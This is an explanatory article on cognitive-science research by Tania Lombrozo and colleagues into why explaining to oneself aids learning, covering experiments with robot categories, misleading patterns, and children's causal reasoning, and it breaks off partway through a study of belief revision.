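# Tania Lombrozo on explaining to oneself, discovery and generalization

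## Why explaining to oneself might help: the competing accounts

Self-explanation means explaining material to oneself while studying it, unprompted or on request. Psychologists have studied it as a way of learning since the late 1980s. They broadly agree that it helps, but they agree much less about why.

In an early experiment, an eighth-grade student read a biology text about the heart, one sentence at a time. Two of the sentences stated that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, and that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the rest of the body. Neither gave the septum's purpose. Explaining the passage to herself, the student concluded that the septum is there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up" and that it is like a wall. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, counted two new pieces of knowledge in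 her remark: the blood on the two sides stays apart, and the septum is solid. She inferred both by combining the two sentences with what she already knew about walls.

Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist at Princeton, studies how people gain knowledge in this way, without new observations. She calls it "learning by thinking". She and Joseph Jay Williams ran experiments on how explaining affects learners when both were at the University of California, Berkeley. Williams later moved to computer science at the University of Toronto.

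### The self-explanation effect

Learners who explain to themselves learn more, and the benefit is greatest on problems that go beyond what they studied. Psychologists call this the self-explanation effect, a name that goes back to a study of just eight physics students. In *Self explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) recorded these college students as they talked their way through worked examples of mechanics problems. A worked example lists the steps of a solution (take the knot as the body, choose these axes) but usually leaves out the reasons. The students could explain as much or as little as they liked, and afterwards they solved the problems at the end of the chapter. According to figures that Chi and colleagues repeat in their 1994 paper, the four better solvers averaged 82 percent correct and had produced 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 46 percent and 2.8 explanations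 for the four weaker solvers.

That correlation comes from only eight people, and able students may simply explain more and also score higher. The 1994 experiment therefore prompted students to explain rather than waiting for them to do so. Fourteen eighth graders read 101 sentences about the human circulatory system one at a time, explaining each aloud. Ten others read the same text twice. Between pretest and posttest, the prompted group gained 32 percent and the rereaders 22 percent. On the harder questions, which required students to infer something the text left out, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 percent. One of these questions asked why the pulmonary vein has no valve. Students could read in the text that valves stop blood from flowing backward, but they had to infer that the trip to the lungs and back is short, that the heart can drive the blood through it with force, and that a valve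 would be unnecessary.

The researchers also worked out each student's mental model of the circulatory system. Eight of the 14 prompted students ended with the most accurate model, in which blood makes one loop through the lungs and another through the rest of the body. Two of the nine rereaders who did not start with that model ended with it. Prompted students with high and low scores on a standard achievement test gained about the same amount.

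However, the prompted students spent an average of 2 hours and 5 minutes on the text, while the rereaders spent 1 hour and 6 minutes. The experimenter also asked the prompted students, but not the rereaders, what some part of the system was for at 22 points. So part of the gain may come from the extra hour, or from the hint that functions matter.

Many other researchers have since run similar experiments. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020), a doctoral thesis that adapts a 2018 meta-analysis, pooled 69 comparisons with 5,917 participants. Learners prompted or directed to explain scored higher than control groups by g = 0.55 (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65), where g is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Clearinghouse Unterricht (2023), a Munich service that summarises education research, interprets this to mean that just over 70 percent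 of the prompted learners did better than the average learner in the control group.

The results for mathematics are more modest. Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found a small to moderate improvement on tests right after the session, but much more limited evidence that the benefit lasts or appears reliably in classrooms.

None of this identifies the cause. Christian Jarrett, the editor of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, noted that the 2018 meta-analysis leaves open which ingredients make self-explanation effective. There are at least three serious candidates.

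### Attention, engagement and putting things into words

The simplest idea is that explaining keeps people engaged with the material. Students can drift off for half a page when they reread, but not for long when they have to say aloud what each sentence means. Edwards, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task*, include greater attention and engagement among the ways explaining might promote deeper processing. Verbalizing may also help, because people have to make a vague thought definite before they can say it. If this account is right, describing the material or thinking aloud about it should work as well as explaining it, provided the student does it for as long and with as much effort.

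A fair amount of evidence supports this account. Chi and colleagues themselves thought that any constructive activity would probably help to some degree. The four students in their experiment who explained the most also drew an average of 18 diagrams each, while the four who explained little drew one, although the numbers varied so much among the heavy explainers that the difference was not statistically significant. In Bisra's pooled analysis, the advantage of explaining was 0.67 when the comparison group had only the basic task to do, and 0.30 when it used some other study strategy or technique. If one may compare across different sets of studies in this way, more than half of the apparent benefit disappears when the other learners have something useful to do.

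Time also matters here, but most experimenters did not report it separately for each group. The explainers' advantage was 0.72 in the 16 comparisons where they took measurably longer, and 0.41 in the five where both groups took about equally long. With so few studies, that difference could be due to chance. But Bisra also describes an experiment in which McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson gave one group of elementary school pupils extra mathematics problems to fill the time that others spent explaining. The two groups learned about equally well.

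The engagement account has more difficulty explaining the remaining advantage of 0.30 over other strategies. This advantage is small and comes from only seven studies, but its confidence interval (0.13 to 0.48) excludes zero.

### Finding gaps and tying new material to old

Another account is that explaining to oneself helps readers fill in what textbooks leave out. The passage on circulation, from a well-regarded school text, covered 22 parts of the system but stated the function of only 11. Chi and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the physics text in the 1989 study presented only 50 to 60 percent of the rules that its problems required. Readers have to supply the rest, and those who try to explain a step soon notice that something is missing. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a report on the 1989 physics students, describes their explanations as new general knowledge that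 helps to complete an incomplete understanding.

The gap may also lie in the reader's own understanding. Most people think they understand how a zipper or a microwave oven works until they try to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, Lombrozo (2024) treats it as a case where explaining corrects a belief without outside feedback.

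Old knowledge can also be wrong. One boy in the 1994 experiment believed that blood flows directly from the lungs to the rest of the body. After reading that oxygenated blood returns to the left atrium of the heart, he explained to himself that the blood has to go back to the heart first, and so corrected that one part of his understanding. Chi and colleagues think that correcting beliefs piecemeal is important. A learner who explains line by line meets many small conflicts between the text and what he believes, and these are easier to fix than a conflict between two complete theories. Their coding of the explanations fits the idea that integration is a large part of self-explanation. About 30 percent combined the text with common sense or background knowledge, and another 41 percent connected a sentence to earlier ones.

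Working out an explanation seems to add something to having it. Bisra tested this against the pooled data and found that learners who produced their own explanations did better than learners who received ready-made ones, by 0.35, though there were only six such comparisons. If the benefit came mainly from the added content, learners should do about as well when a teacher supplies the missing explanations.

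### Looking for a pattern

In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) instead ask what people are trying to produce when they try to explain something. They take their answer from the philosophy of science.

Suppose Bob has a cold, and someone explains it by saying that he caught a germ from another person. According to one family of theories, this counts as an explanation because it shows that Bob's cold is an instance of a general pattern in which germs spread between people and make them ill. Showing that a particular case fits a general pattern is called subsumption. The germ pattern also accounts for many other facts about who gets sick and how diseases spread. Accounting for many different observations with one pattern is called unification, and the philosophers Michael Friedman (1974) and Philip Kitcher (1981, 1989) thought this was what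 made explanations valuable.

Williams and Lombrozo turn this into a claim about learning, the subsumptive constraints account. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation has to show how the case at hand fits a general pattern.
2. Someone who tries to explain therefore has to look for a pattern that covers the case.
3. A pattern that covers more of the observations makes a better explanation, so a learner whose pattern fits only some of them has a reason to keep looking.
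4. Once the learner has found a broad pattern, she can apply it to cases that she has never seen.

They illustrate the last step with an example from everyday psychology. Someone who explains a friend's behaviour by a personality trait can use that trait to predict what the friend will do in quite different situations.

The best argument for this account, before any new experiment, is that it fits what is known about when self-explanation helps. The largest benefits appear on problems that go beyond the material, and learners need a general pattern to solve those. Closer attention, by contrast, should improve learning broadly, including memory for details. A weakness of the account is that philosophers have never agreed on what an explanation is. Some emphasise causes, others logical or probabilistic relations. Williams and Lombrozo acknowledge this disagreement and adopt the pattern view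 as a starting point for psychology.

Classroom studies cannot do much to distinguish this account from the others either. When the student compared the septum to a wall, she arguably brought it under a general pattern, that walls keep things apart. But she also used everyday knowledge to fill a gap in the text, and she was certainly paying attention.

### Where the accounts part

All three accounts can be true together. In *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life*, Lombrozo considers it almost certain that explaining affects learning through more than one mechanism. A learner looking for a pattern will probably pay closer attention and notice more gaps, and she may also compare cases. Edwards and colleagues point out that a why-question often contains a hidden contrast. For example, to ask why flames burn upward is to ask why they do not burn downward. They propose that explaining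 helps partly because it prompts such comparisons. If so, comparison is one way people find patterns.

The accounts make different predictions about whether explaining beats other, equally active ways of studying, and whether it does so only for some kinds of learning. If explaining helps only by keeping students engaged, a student who describes the material with the same effort should learn just as much. If the benefit comes from links to existing knowledge, it should shrink when there is hardly any knowledge to link to. The subsumptive constraints account predicts that even then, explainers will be better at discovering broad patterns but have no particular advantage in remembering details. Williams and Lombrozo tested this prediction with made-up categories of alien robots, which nobody knows anything about beforehand.

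The other question is whether explaining can make learning worse. If explaining helps by increasing attention, it should do no harm apart from the time it takes. Mistakes are also of little concern on the gap-filling account. About a quarter of the explanations in the 1989 and 1994 studies were wrong, and Chi and colleagues found no sign that this hurt the students. They suggest that a wrong explanation may even help, because the text will eventually contradict it and the learner can then repair it. For this to happen, the text must be reliably correct and continue long enough to expose the mistake.

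Williams and Lombrozo, by contrast, expect explaining to do harm under certain conditions. If explaining pushes people to find patterns, it should do so even where there is no pattern, where the few cases they have seen are unrepresentative, or where a pattern has exceptions. Learners may then overgeneralize, applying a pattern to cases it does not fit. Williams and Lombrozo mention conspiracy theories and social stereotypes as possible examples, but acknowledge that this is speculation. Experiments on patterns with exceptions came later.

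Showing that explaining can harm learning would not be enough to prove them right. Earlier research, which they cite, had found that people who explain why a hypothesis is true come to believe it more strongly, so explaining could mislead people just by entrenching their first guess. To support the subsumptive constraints account, they would have to show specifically that explaining makes learners keep looking for a broad pattern when memorising the individual cases would work better.

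## Does explaining steer learners toward broad patterns?

Williams and Lombrozo used eight cartoon robots from an imaginary planet in their 2010 experiments. Four belong to an artificial category called "glorps" and four to another called "drents". Each robot has one colour on its left side and another on its right, a square or round body, and feet in some geometric shape.

The colours have nothing to do with the category. Body shape correctly sorts six of the eight robots, since three of the four glorps are square and three of the four drents are round. The feet correctly sort all eight, but people rarely spot this rule. No two robots have the same feet, yet all four glorps have pointy ones and all four drents have flat ones. To find the rule, a learner has to see the feet as "pointy" or "flat" rather than as specific shapes, such as a triangle or a square.

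The competing accounts lead to different predictions about who should find the foot rule. If explaining helps by focusing attention, anyone who studies the robots equally closely should find the rule just as often. If it helps by putting thoughts into words, only people who study silently should find the rule less often. Prior knowledge favours neither feet nor bodies. If explaining makes people hold on to their first guesses, explainers should stick with the body rule, which most people notice first. Williams and Lombrozo predicted that explainers would find the foot rule more often than every other group, because the body rule leaves two robots unexplained.

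### Three experiments with robots

In Experiment 1, 150 people saw the robots one at a time for 50 seconds each, while a sheet beside them showed all eight. Half typed an explanation of why each robot might be a glorp or a drent, and half typed a description. In Experiment 2, 240 people first saw every robot several times, then either explained or thought aloud about just two, for 90 seconds each. In Experiment 3, 120 students had all eight robots on screen for two minutes, and either typed explanations or studied however they liked. Afterwards everyone sorted new robots and reported what they thought distinguished the two kinds.

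| Experiment | Explainers compared with | Reported the foot rule (explainers / others) | Reported the body rule (explainers / others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | people describing | 26 of 75 / 6 of 75 | 14 of 75 / 40 of 75 |
| 2 | people thinking aloud | 48 of 120 / 16 of 120 | 29 of 120 / 39 of 120 |
| 3 | people studying freely | 17 of 60 / 8 of 60 | 9 of 60 / 19 of 60 |

Explainers found the foot rule roughly two to four times as often as the others. They had also grasped it as a general pattern, since they were more likely to sort robots correctly when Williams and Lombrozo showed people robots with new foot shapes.

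Still, most explainers missed the foot rule in all three experiments. Even in Experiment 2, where they did best, 60 percent failed to report it. In Experiment 1, 35 of the 75 explainers reported neither rule. Prompting learners to explain makes them more likely to find a broad pattern, but they are still unlikely to find a subtle one.

### Attention, words and hints

Attention does not explain these results well. The describers in Experiment 1 mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, but they named particular shapes, such as triangles. Explainers used more general words, even for the colours, which followed no pattern. They wrote of "warm" colours, for example. They seem to have been trying out broader descriptions of everything, and one of these happened to fit the pattern.

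Putting thoughts into words can't fully account for the explainers' advantage either, since describing and thinking aloud both require it. Describing may have made people worse at finding rules, or thinking aloud may have distracted them. But in Experiment 3 the comparison group did neither task, and explainers still did better. Each of the three comparisons has a different weakness.

Experiment 1 counts against a more awkward possibility, that asking people to explain why a robot is a glorp simply tells them there is a rule to find. Forty of the 75 explainers and 46 of the 75 describers reported one of the two rules, so the describers found rules too, but mostly settled for the one about the body. In the other two experiments, everyone knew in advance that they would have to sort new robots. In Experiment 3, Williams and Lombrozo also asked how likely it was that a single feature separated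 all the glorps from all the drents. Answers averaged 38 percent among explainers and 42 percent among free studiers, so the prompt to explain had not convinced people that such a feature existed.

One version of this worry remains, which is that people may take "explain" as a request for a feature that defines the category without exception. Williams and Lombrozo reply that this hardly competes with their account, because they think explaining largely means looking for a pattern that covers the case. The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether people need to construct explanations or only need to know what kind of rule to look for. A group told simply to find a rule that fits all eight robots would have helped settle this, but none of the three experiments included one.

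Some evidence comes from people who explained without being asked. In Experiment 3, 23 of the 60 participants who studied freely said they had been trying to explain why the robots belonged to their categories. Five of those 23 found the foot rule, compared with three of the other 37. Among participants who were prompted to explain, 14 of the 29 who said they had tried to do so found the rule, compared with three of the other 31. However, people may be more likely to say they were explaining once they have found an answer.

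### Exceptions and details

Experiment 2 also tested whether it matters which robots people explain. Half the participants worked on two robots that fit the body rule, and half on the two exceptions to it. Of the 60 people who explained the exceptions, 26 reported the foot rule, compared with 22 of the 60 who explained robots that fit, but the difference was not significant. Judging by how people sorted robots with new feet, 30 people who explained exceptions had found the rule, compared with 21 who explained robots that fit. That difference was not significant either. Only average sorting accuracy was reliably higher among people who explained exceptions, so the evidence that explaining exceptions helps more is weak.

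It is clearer that noticing an exception is not enough to find the foot rule. Because of an error in running the experiment, Williams and Lombrozo have usable answers about whether people noticed exceptions from only 51 of the 120 who thought aloud. Thirty-three of those 51 had noticed that the body rule had exceptions, yet only 16 of all 120 reported the foot rule. Most of them apparently saw that the body rule was imperfect but either looked no further or found nothing.

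In Experiment 1, the describers were better than the explainers at telling the original robots from similar new ones, at least for the six that fit the body rule. The gap was significant only among people who reported neither rule, so it probably didn't arise because explainers who had found the foot rule stopped paying attention to everything else.

It is less clear whether explaining harms memory for details or describing helps it. Explainers remembered about as much as people who thought aloud or studied freely, which suggests that describing helps. However, everyone in Experiment 2 had already seen each robot several times, which may have hidden a difference. Either way, Williams and Lombrozo suggest that describing or memorising may be more useful when the facts themselves matter, or when a student does not yet know enough to find the pattern behind them.

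### What people already know

Williams and Lombrozo (2013), in *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, deliberately reintroduced some of the prior knowledge that the 2010 robots were meant to exclude. In the first of four experiments, 407 students studied eight robots for two minutes. Two rules now fit all eight, one based on whether the feet were pointy or flat and the other on which of the two antennae was shorter. Some students learned the robots as glorps and drents, while others learned the same robots as "outdoor" and "indoor" robots, names that make feet obviously relevant and antennae much less so.

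Explaining and meaningful names each had little effect on use of the foot rule, but together they had a large one. Among students who explained robots labeled as outdoor or indoor, 61 percent sorted new robots mainly by their feet, compared with 30 to 36 percent in the other three groups. Among those who explained robots with nonsense names, 60 percent sorted mainly by the antennae. Students who studied freely often sorted new robots by their overall resemblance to ones they had seen, without using a rule.

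This seems to support the view that explaining links new material to old. Williams and Lombrozo fit it into their own account using the idea of a pattern's scope, meaning all the cases it applies to, seen and unseen. Learners cannot observe scope directly, so they have to estimate it from clues such as how many robots fit the pattern and whether the pattern makes sense. On their account, explainers draw on what they know because they want a pattern that will hold beyond the eight robots in front of them.

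Explainers were also more likely than free studiers to find exactly one rule, but no more likely to find both. Among students who had found one rule, explainers were less likely to have found the other. A general boost to learning would not produce these results. In a second experiment, with 554 people recruited online, the comparison group wrote down their thoughts instead of studying freely, and there were four patterns to find. The result was the same, although the two groups wrote about the same amount (18 and 19.5 words on average).

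The appeal to scope makes the account harder to refute. In a third experiment, with 543 people, most found both patterns. Explainers who saw meaningful names then relied more than the others on the pattern that the names suggested, even though they could see it in only six robots and the competing pattern in all eight. In 2010, explainers had preferred a pattern that covered eight robots over one that covered six. If both preferences count as a search for scope, it is hard to say what result would count against the account.

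Williams and Lombrozo designed the fourth experiment to deal with this. Its 682 participants saw just one robot of each kind, and some of them learned that the robots' makers had flipped a coin to decide which robots to call "outdoor" and which "indoor". A name assigned in this way is no guide to a robot's feet, so explainers who knew about the coin flip should have stopped relying on it. As predicted, when participants sorted new robots, explaining made them rely more on the feature that matched the names only if they had not been told of a coin flip, though the effect was small (about a quarter of a standard deviation). But when participants estimated how common each feature would be among robots not yet seen, explainers favoured the feature that matched the names even if they knew about the coin flip, contrary to the prediction.

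### Comparing the robots

Edwards and colleagues tested whether explainers find broad patterns by making comparisons. In their first experiment, 157 adults studied eight similar robots. Two rules fit all eight robots, and two others fit six. Some people explained why each robot belonged to its category, some listed similarities and differences between pairs of robots from the same category, some did both, and some wrote down their thoughts. Everyone studied for the same total time.

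Again, the prompt to explain made people more likely to find a rule without exceptions, but the prompt to compare made them less likely to. People asked only to explain even reported more comparing than people asked only to compare, with average ratings of 5.5 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale.

The reason may be what people compare. Someone who looks at two glorps, one with triangular feet and one with diamond-shaped feet, will probably conclude that glorps differ in their feet. They would have to look at all four glorps to see that every foot is pointy. In a second experiment, with 497 people, Edwards and colleagues asked some participants to compare all the members of a category at once. They found a rule with no exceptions more often than participants who compared pairs, but participants who explained the whole group did even better. In a third experiment, with 284 people, the benefit of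 comparing whole groups over comparing pairs was not significant.

That third experiment also measured how much of the effect of explaining was due to comparison. Explainers reported more comparing across whole categories, and people who reported more of this comparing were more likely to find a rule. It accounted for part of the benefit of explaining, but a significant part remained. The analysis depends on people's ratings of their own thinking, which they gave after reporting their rules. Someone who has just written that all glorps have pointy feet will naturally recall having looked at all the glorps. Edwards and colleagues also excluded 145 people, a third of everyone they tested, mostly for failing attention checks or having taken part before, though exclusion rates were similar in each condition.

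Comparison adds detail to the subsumptive constraints account more than it competes with it. Zheng and Gentner (2026) likewise propose that comparison is a key process through which explaining leads people to broad patterns. Comparison would become a rival account if comparing whole groups worked as well as explaining them, but so far it has not.

### Coming up with rules and judging them

Explaining could help people think of a broad rule or recognise a good one once they have thought of it. Brockbank and Walker (2022) separated these two possibilities in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*. They showed 86 students a series of fishing lures, each made of two stacked shapes, and told them whether each lure had caught a fish. Lures with a pointy shape at the bottom always caught a fish. After seeing each result, half the students explained it and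 half described the lure.

When asked afterwards for the best rule, 51 percent of the explainers gave a correct one, compared with 19 percent of the describers. Explainers did not remember the lures any better than describers did. They also mentioned fewer features, about one per lure compared with the describers' four, but more of theirs were general, such as "pointy". So the explainers' success probably did not come from considering more rules or paying closer attention overall.

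The students then rated six possible rules with all the evidence in front of them. Both groups gave the correct rule nearly the highest possible rating. There was a small difference in the explainers' favour in a simple test, but not in a fuller analysis that allowed for differences between individuals. Brockbank and Walker therefore ran a second experiment with 164 students, a finer rating scale and no request to come up with a rule first. Explainers rated the correct rule 81 out of 100 on average and describers 85, which is not a significant difference. The groups did not differ on any of the other seven rules either.

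This result narrows the subsumptive constraints account without contradicting it. People appear to like a broad rule when they see one, whether or not they have been explaining, but explaining makes them more likely to think of it. Still, it is probably too simple to say that explaining affects how people generate rules and not how they evaluate them. In the third experiment of Williams and Lombrozo (2013), most people had already found both patterns, and explaining still affected which one they used. Brockbank and Walker also mention an earlier study by Williams and others in which explaining helped people with statistics problems even after they had learned the correct procedure. Judging the lure rules was easy because the evidence was on the screen and strongly favoured one simple rule. Explaining may matter more when the evidence leaves a choice or is hard to weigh.

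The lure experiment is also the most useful replication of the robot result so far. It used new materials, and neither Williams nor Lombrozo was an author, although Walker has worked with both. The finding that explainers are better at discovering rules without exceptions has held up well across these studies, but the evidence that they are less likely to report a partial rule, like the body rule, is less consistent. Edwards and colleagues found this effect in their first experiment. Their second showed no difference between explaining and comparing, but in their third, explainers were less likely to report a partial rule than people who wrote down their thoughts.

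### Five- and six-year-olds

Young children can also find broader patterns when someone asks them why. In *Ask me why, don't tell me why*, Brockbank, Lombrozo and colleagues (2022) played a card game with 46 five- and six-year-olds. An experimenter laid down a card with two identical shapes, such as two squares, and then two more cards, one with two circles and the other with a square and a triangle. Children of this age usually match the two squares with the card that has another square. The experimenter instead chose the two circles, which match the first card only because they are also a pair of identical shapes.

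Half the children had to explain why the experimenter had chosen that card, and the other half only had to point to it. After two such rounds the children chose for themselves twice, and this repeated until each child had made six choices. Those who explained chose the matching pair an average of 4.78 times out of six, compared with 1.44 for the others. The difference appeared from the first choice, when 78 percent of the explainers and 22 percent of the others picked the pair.

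That is a much larger effect than in the robot experiments, but the control condition was also weaker. Pointing to a card takes less thought than answering a question about it, and it requires no words. Brockbank and colleagues checked whether saying "same" or "different" helped, and found no significant link between using these words and choosing the pair. The six children who mostly explained the choices by the shapes themselves did little better than the children who only pointed. With so few children, it is hard to know whether their explanations led them to the wrong match or just expressed a preference they already had.

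The rule the children learned may also have been simpler than it looks. The first card the experimenter laid down always showed two identical shapes, so a child could succeed by always picking the card with a pair, without comparing it with the first card.

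## When explaining leads to overgeneralization

In the robot experiments, one rule always fit every robot, so people who kept looking for a broad pattern could find one. A task without such a rule better distinguishes the competing accounts, because extra effort should do no harm there but a search for patterns could. In *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns* (2011), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, a psychologist at New York University, compare this test to the study of visual illusions, where mistakes reveal how normal vision works.

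Psychologists already knew that explaining could have drawbacks. Needham and Begg found in 1991 that people who explained the solutions to riddle-like problems did better on similar new problems than people who memorised the solutions, but remembered the original examples less well. That could mean that people learn whatever they are instructed to focus on. Evidence for the subsumptive constraints account would have to show a more specific harm, which occurs when a pattern is misleading but not when it holds.

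### Ten vehicles

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, asked 240 people to learn which of ten made-up vehicles were called "Dax" and which "Kez". Each vehicle was a list of five features. One was a colour unique to that vehicle. Another related to climate. A Dax might drive on glaciers or have heavy insulation, while a Kez might drive in jungles or have light insulation. The other three, such as the number of doors, didn't help tell a Dax from a Kez.

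People guessed each vehicle's category, saw the right answer and then had seven seconds to study it. Half explained aloud why the vehicle might be a Dax or a Kez, and the other half said aloud whatever they were thinking. They went through the ten vehicles until they got all of them right in one pass or had done 15 passes.

For half the people in each group, sorting by climate gave the right answer for all ten vehicles. For the rest, the researchers swapped the climate features of one randomly chosen Dax and one randomly chosen Kez on every pass. The red vehicle, for example, is a Dax and normally has heavy insulation. If it trades features with the maroon Kez, it has light insulation for that pass, and anyone who sorts by climate gets both vehicles wrong. Someone who sorts by climate therefore scores eight out of ten on every pass, while someone who memorises the colours can reach ten.

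When climate was misleading, explainers took 0.38 standard deviations longer to learn the vehicles. Fifty-two percent of them never completed a perfect pass, compared with 25 percent of those who thought aloud. When climate was reliable, explainers learned a little faster, but the difference was not significant (p = .16).

Afterwards, everyone saw single features and said which category each belonged to. Explainers made fewer errors than the others on climate features and more on colours, whether climate had been reliable or misleading. If explaining had slowed people down just by using up their seven seconds, explainers should have known less about the climate features too.

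One objection carries over from the robot experiments: the request to explain may itself suggest that there is a pattern to find.

### Ten people who give to charity

Williams and colleagues designed their second experiment to deal with this objection. They asked 164 people to learn which of ten invented individuals often gave to charity and which rarely did. Half explained each individual's behaviour aloud while studying. The other half knew they would have to explain it only later, so both groups had the same reason to expect an explanation existed.

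Each of the ten individuals had a name, a picture, an age and a personality trait, plus two details that didn't help predict giving. In the reliable version, age and personality each predicted giving perfectly. For example, the younger, outgoing people might all give rarely and the older, reserved ones often. In the misleading version, each of these patterns failed for two individuals, so learners needed the names or pictures to get everyone right. Learners went through all ten individuals five times.

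Explainers made more errors than the control group when the patterns were misleading, by 0.54 standard deviations. When the patterns were reliable, the groups hardly differed (0.08), so explaining did not significantly improve learning speed or accuracy in either experiment. This is a problem for an account meant to explain why explaining helps. However, Williams and colleagues expect explaining to make little difference when patterns are easy to find without it, which may have been the case here.

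The errors in the charity experiment look only partly like overgeneralization. Explainers did worse than the control group on the exceptions by the second pass and still did worse on the fifth, after seeing the right answer every time. But someone who simply applies a pattern too widely should do well on the people who fit it, and explainers did slightly worse on those people too, though not significantly. The test of whether explaining hurt performance more on the exceptions than on the rest narrowly missed significance (p = .054). Williams and colleagues speculate that explainers switched between age and personality when one of them failed. Recordings of what people said might have shown whether they did, but a computer error destroyed nearly all of the recordings in both experiments.

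The control group here could also study in silence, so having to talk may have hurt the explainers. The vehicle experiment makes that less likely, because both groups talked, and this experiment in turn addresses the main weakness of the vehicle experiment.

The 2011 paper reports an earlier version of the charity experiment, with 188 people and only one pattern, and its results were weaker. When the pattern was misleading, explainers tended to make more errors on the exceptions during the first two passes, but the difference was not significant (p = .085) and shrank with practice. Tests after the learning phase found no significant effect of explaining. The harm from explaining is probably real, but it seems moderate, and repeated correction can sometimes remove it.

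### What is wrong with an exception

An exception makes a rule both less accurate and less general. In *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, Kon and Lombrozo (2017) tested which of these bothers people who are explaining. They showed people eight creatures, four that ate flies and four that ate crabs. Snouts pointed up on all the fly-eaters and down on all the crab-eaters. A more obvious rule, that land creatures eat flies and water creatures eat crabs, fit six of the eight.

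The two exceptions to the habitat rule had nothing in common for some participants, but for others both were newborns, green and sitting in a nest. Participants who saw the newborns could predict every creature's diet from its habitat if they remembered that the rule was reversed for newborns. If explainers only want accurate predictions, they should be content with that and have no more reason than anyone else to look for the snout rule.

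Among the 319 people who passed the attention checks, explainers reported the snout rule more often than people who wrote down their thoughts. Making the exceptions predictable did not significantly weaken this effect. But when the people who saw newborns were analyzed separately, the effect of explaining was not significant (p = .17). In a second experiment, 103 people guessed each diet before learning it, and the results were similar. Explaining had a borderline effect overall (p = .05), which disappeared when Kon and Lombrozo included the 61 people they had excluded.

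This is modest evidence that explainers want a general rule and not just correct predictions. They also seem to value accuracy. In the first experiment, people rated the two rules as explanations on a seven-point scale. They rated the snout rule 2.4 points higher than the habitat rule when the exceptions were arbitrary, but only 1.2 points higher when the exceptions were newborns.

Rules without exceptions are rare outside the laboratory, so it matters whether explaining helps when there is no perfect rule to find. Kon and Lombrozo (2018), in *Seeking Ideal Explanations in a Non-Ideal World*, gave people twelve items to study, such as flowers of two kinds. In the condition without a perfect rule, an easy rule fit eight items and a subtle one fit ten. About 15 percent of explainers found the subtle rule, compared with about 9 percent of people who wrote down their thoughts. Explaining did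 not make people less likely to report the easy rule.

The difference barely reached significance (p = .05) after Kon and Lombrozo found their first sample inconclusive and collected more data. Adding participants after looking at the results makes a false positive more likely. Kon and Lombrozo also excluded 1,007 people who failed attention or memory checks, leaving 1,293 across all conditions.

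If the result holds up, it fits with the vehicle experiment better than it first seems to. The people who studied flowers only had to report patterns, so a rule with two exceptions counted as a success. In the vehicle experiment, people who relied on such a rule could never finish. Explaining may help people who want to know what usually happens and still hinder those who have to get every case right.

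### Children weighing evidence against belief

A learner's prior beliefs also affect how she treats exceptions. Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*, studied this with 114 five-year-olds and a machine that played music when certain blocks were on it. Each child watched the experimenter try eight blocks. After each one, half the children explained why the machine had or had not played, and half reported what had happened. All the children then chose which of two new blocks would work, in two questions that set one possible rule against another.

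In the first study both rules were about colour, so children had no reason to prefer either in advance. One rule fit all eight blocks and the other fit six. Explainers followed the perfect rule 1.34 times out of two on average, compared with 0.98 for the other children. In the second study a colour rule and a size rule both fit all eight blocks. Children tend to expect big, heavy things to have more effect, and explainers followed the size rule more often than the others (1.28 times compared with 0.72).

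The third study set the evidence against what children already believed about size. Colour now fit all eight blocks, since those with a blue band worked and those with a yellow band did not. Size fit only six, because one small block worked and one large block failed. Children who reported what happened chose by colour an average of 1.78 times out of two, compared with 1.22 for children who explained. The explainers still favoured colour overall, but the evidence influenced them less.

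Walker and colleagues calculated how far the evidence should have moved them. They used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, which multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much better it predicts the evidence than its rival does. From the predictions of 18 other five-year-olds, they estimated that children began with a 51 percent belief that large blocks work and about 16 percent that blue ones do. They also estimated that children expected about 6 percent of blocks to break whatever rule was true. The calculation then goes as follows:

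1. Before seeing any blocks, size is ahead of colour by about 3 to 1.
2. Six of the blocks fit both rules, so they leave the odds unchanged.
3. Each of the two exceptions to the size rule is about 16 times as likely if the colour rule is true (0.94 divided by 0.06). Together they favour colour by about 245 to 1.
4. Dividing 245 by the initial lead of about 3 gives odds of roughly 79 to 1 for colour, a probability of 98.7 percent.

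The children who only reported what happened relied on colour more than the explainers did. This counts against the idea that explaining just makes children pay more attention, since closer attention to the blocks should have made them rely more on colour. It also means that explaining does not always lead learners to the pattern that fits the most cases they have seen.

Each group had 18 children, so the result needs repeating. The order of the blocks may also have mattered. The exceptions came fifth and sixth, and 44 percent of the children who were explaining then switched to explanations about colour. Explanations about size became more common again with the next two blocks, which fit both rules. Walker and colleagues also point out that Bayes' rule may be the wrong standard. Size may have appealed to children partly because they could imagine how a heavy block would set off a machine,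 and their answers might be judged differently under a more complex model.

### When explaining an exception helps

These results seem to conflict with the robot experiments, where explaining the exceptions to the body rule did no harm and may even have helped people find the foot rule. The results most likely differ because the foot rule covered the robot exceptions, while no broader rule covered the exceptions in the misleading vehicle task. The researchers had swapped the vehicles' features at random, so a learner who asked why a lightly insulated vehicle was a Dax could not find a good answer.

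A deeper rule is not enough by itself, however. Williams, Walker and Lombrozo (2012), in *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies*, had 275 adults work out how a university ranked students from different classes. The participants saw five pairs of students, with each student's score and some statistics about the class. The university ranked students by how far they scored above their class average, relative to the spread of scores in that class. So a student with 69 in a class that averages 65, where scores typically lie 3 points from the average, outranks a student with 85 in a class that averages 79, where scores typically lie 8 points away. The first student is above average by 1.33 times the typical distance, and the second by 0.75 times.

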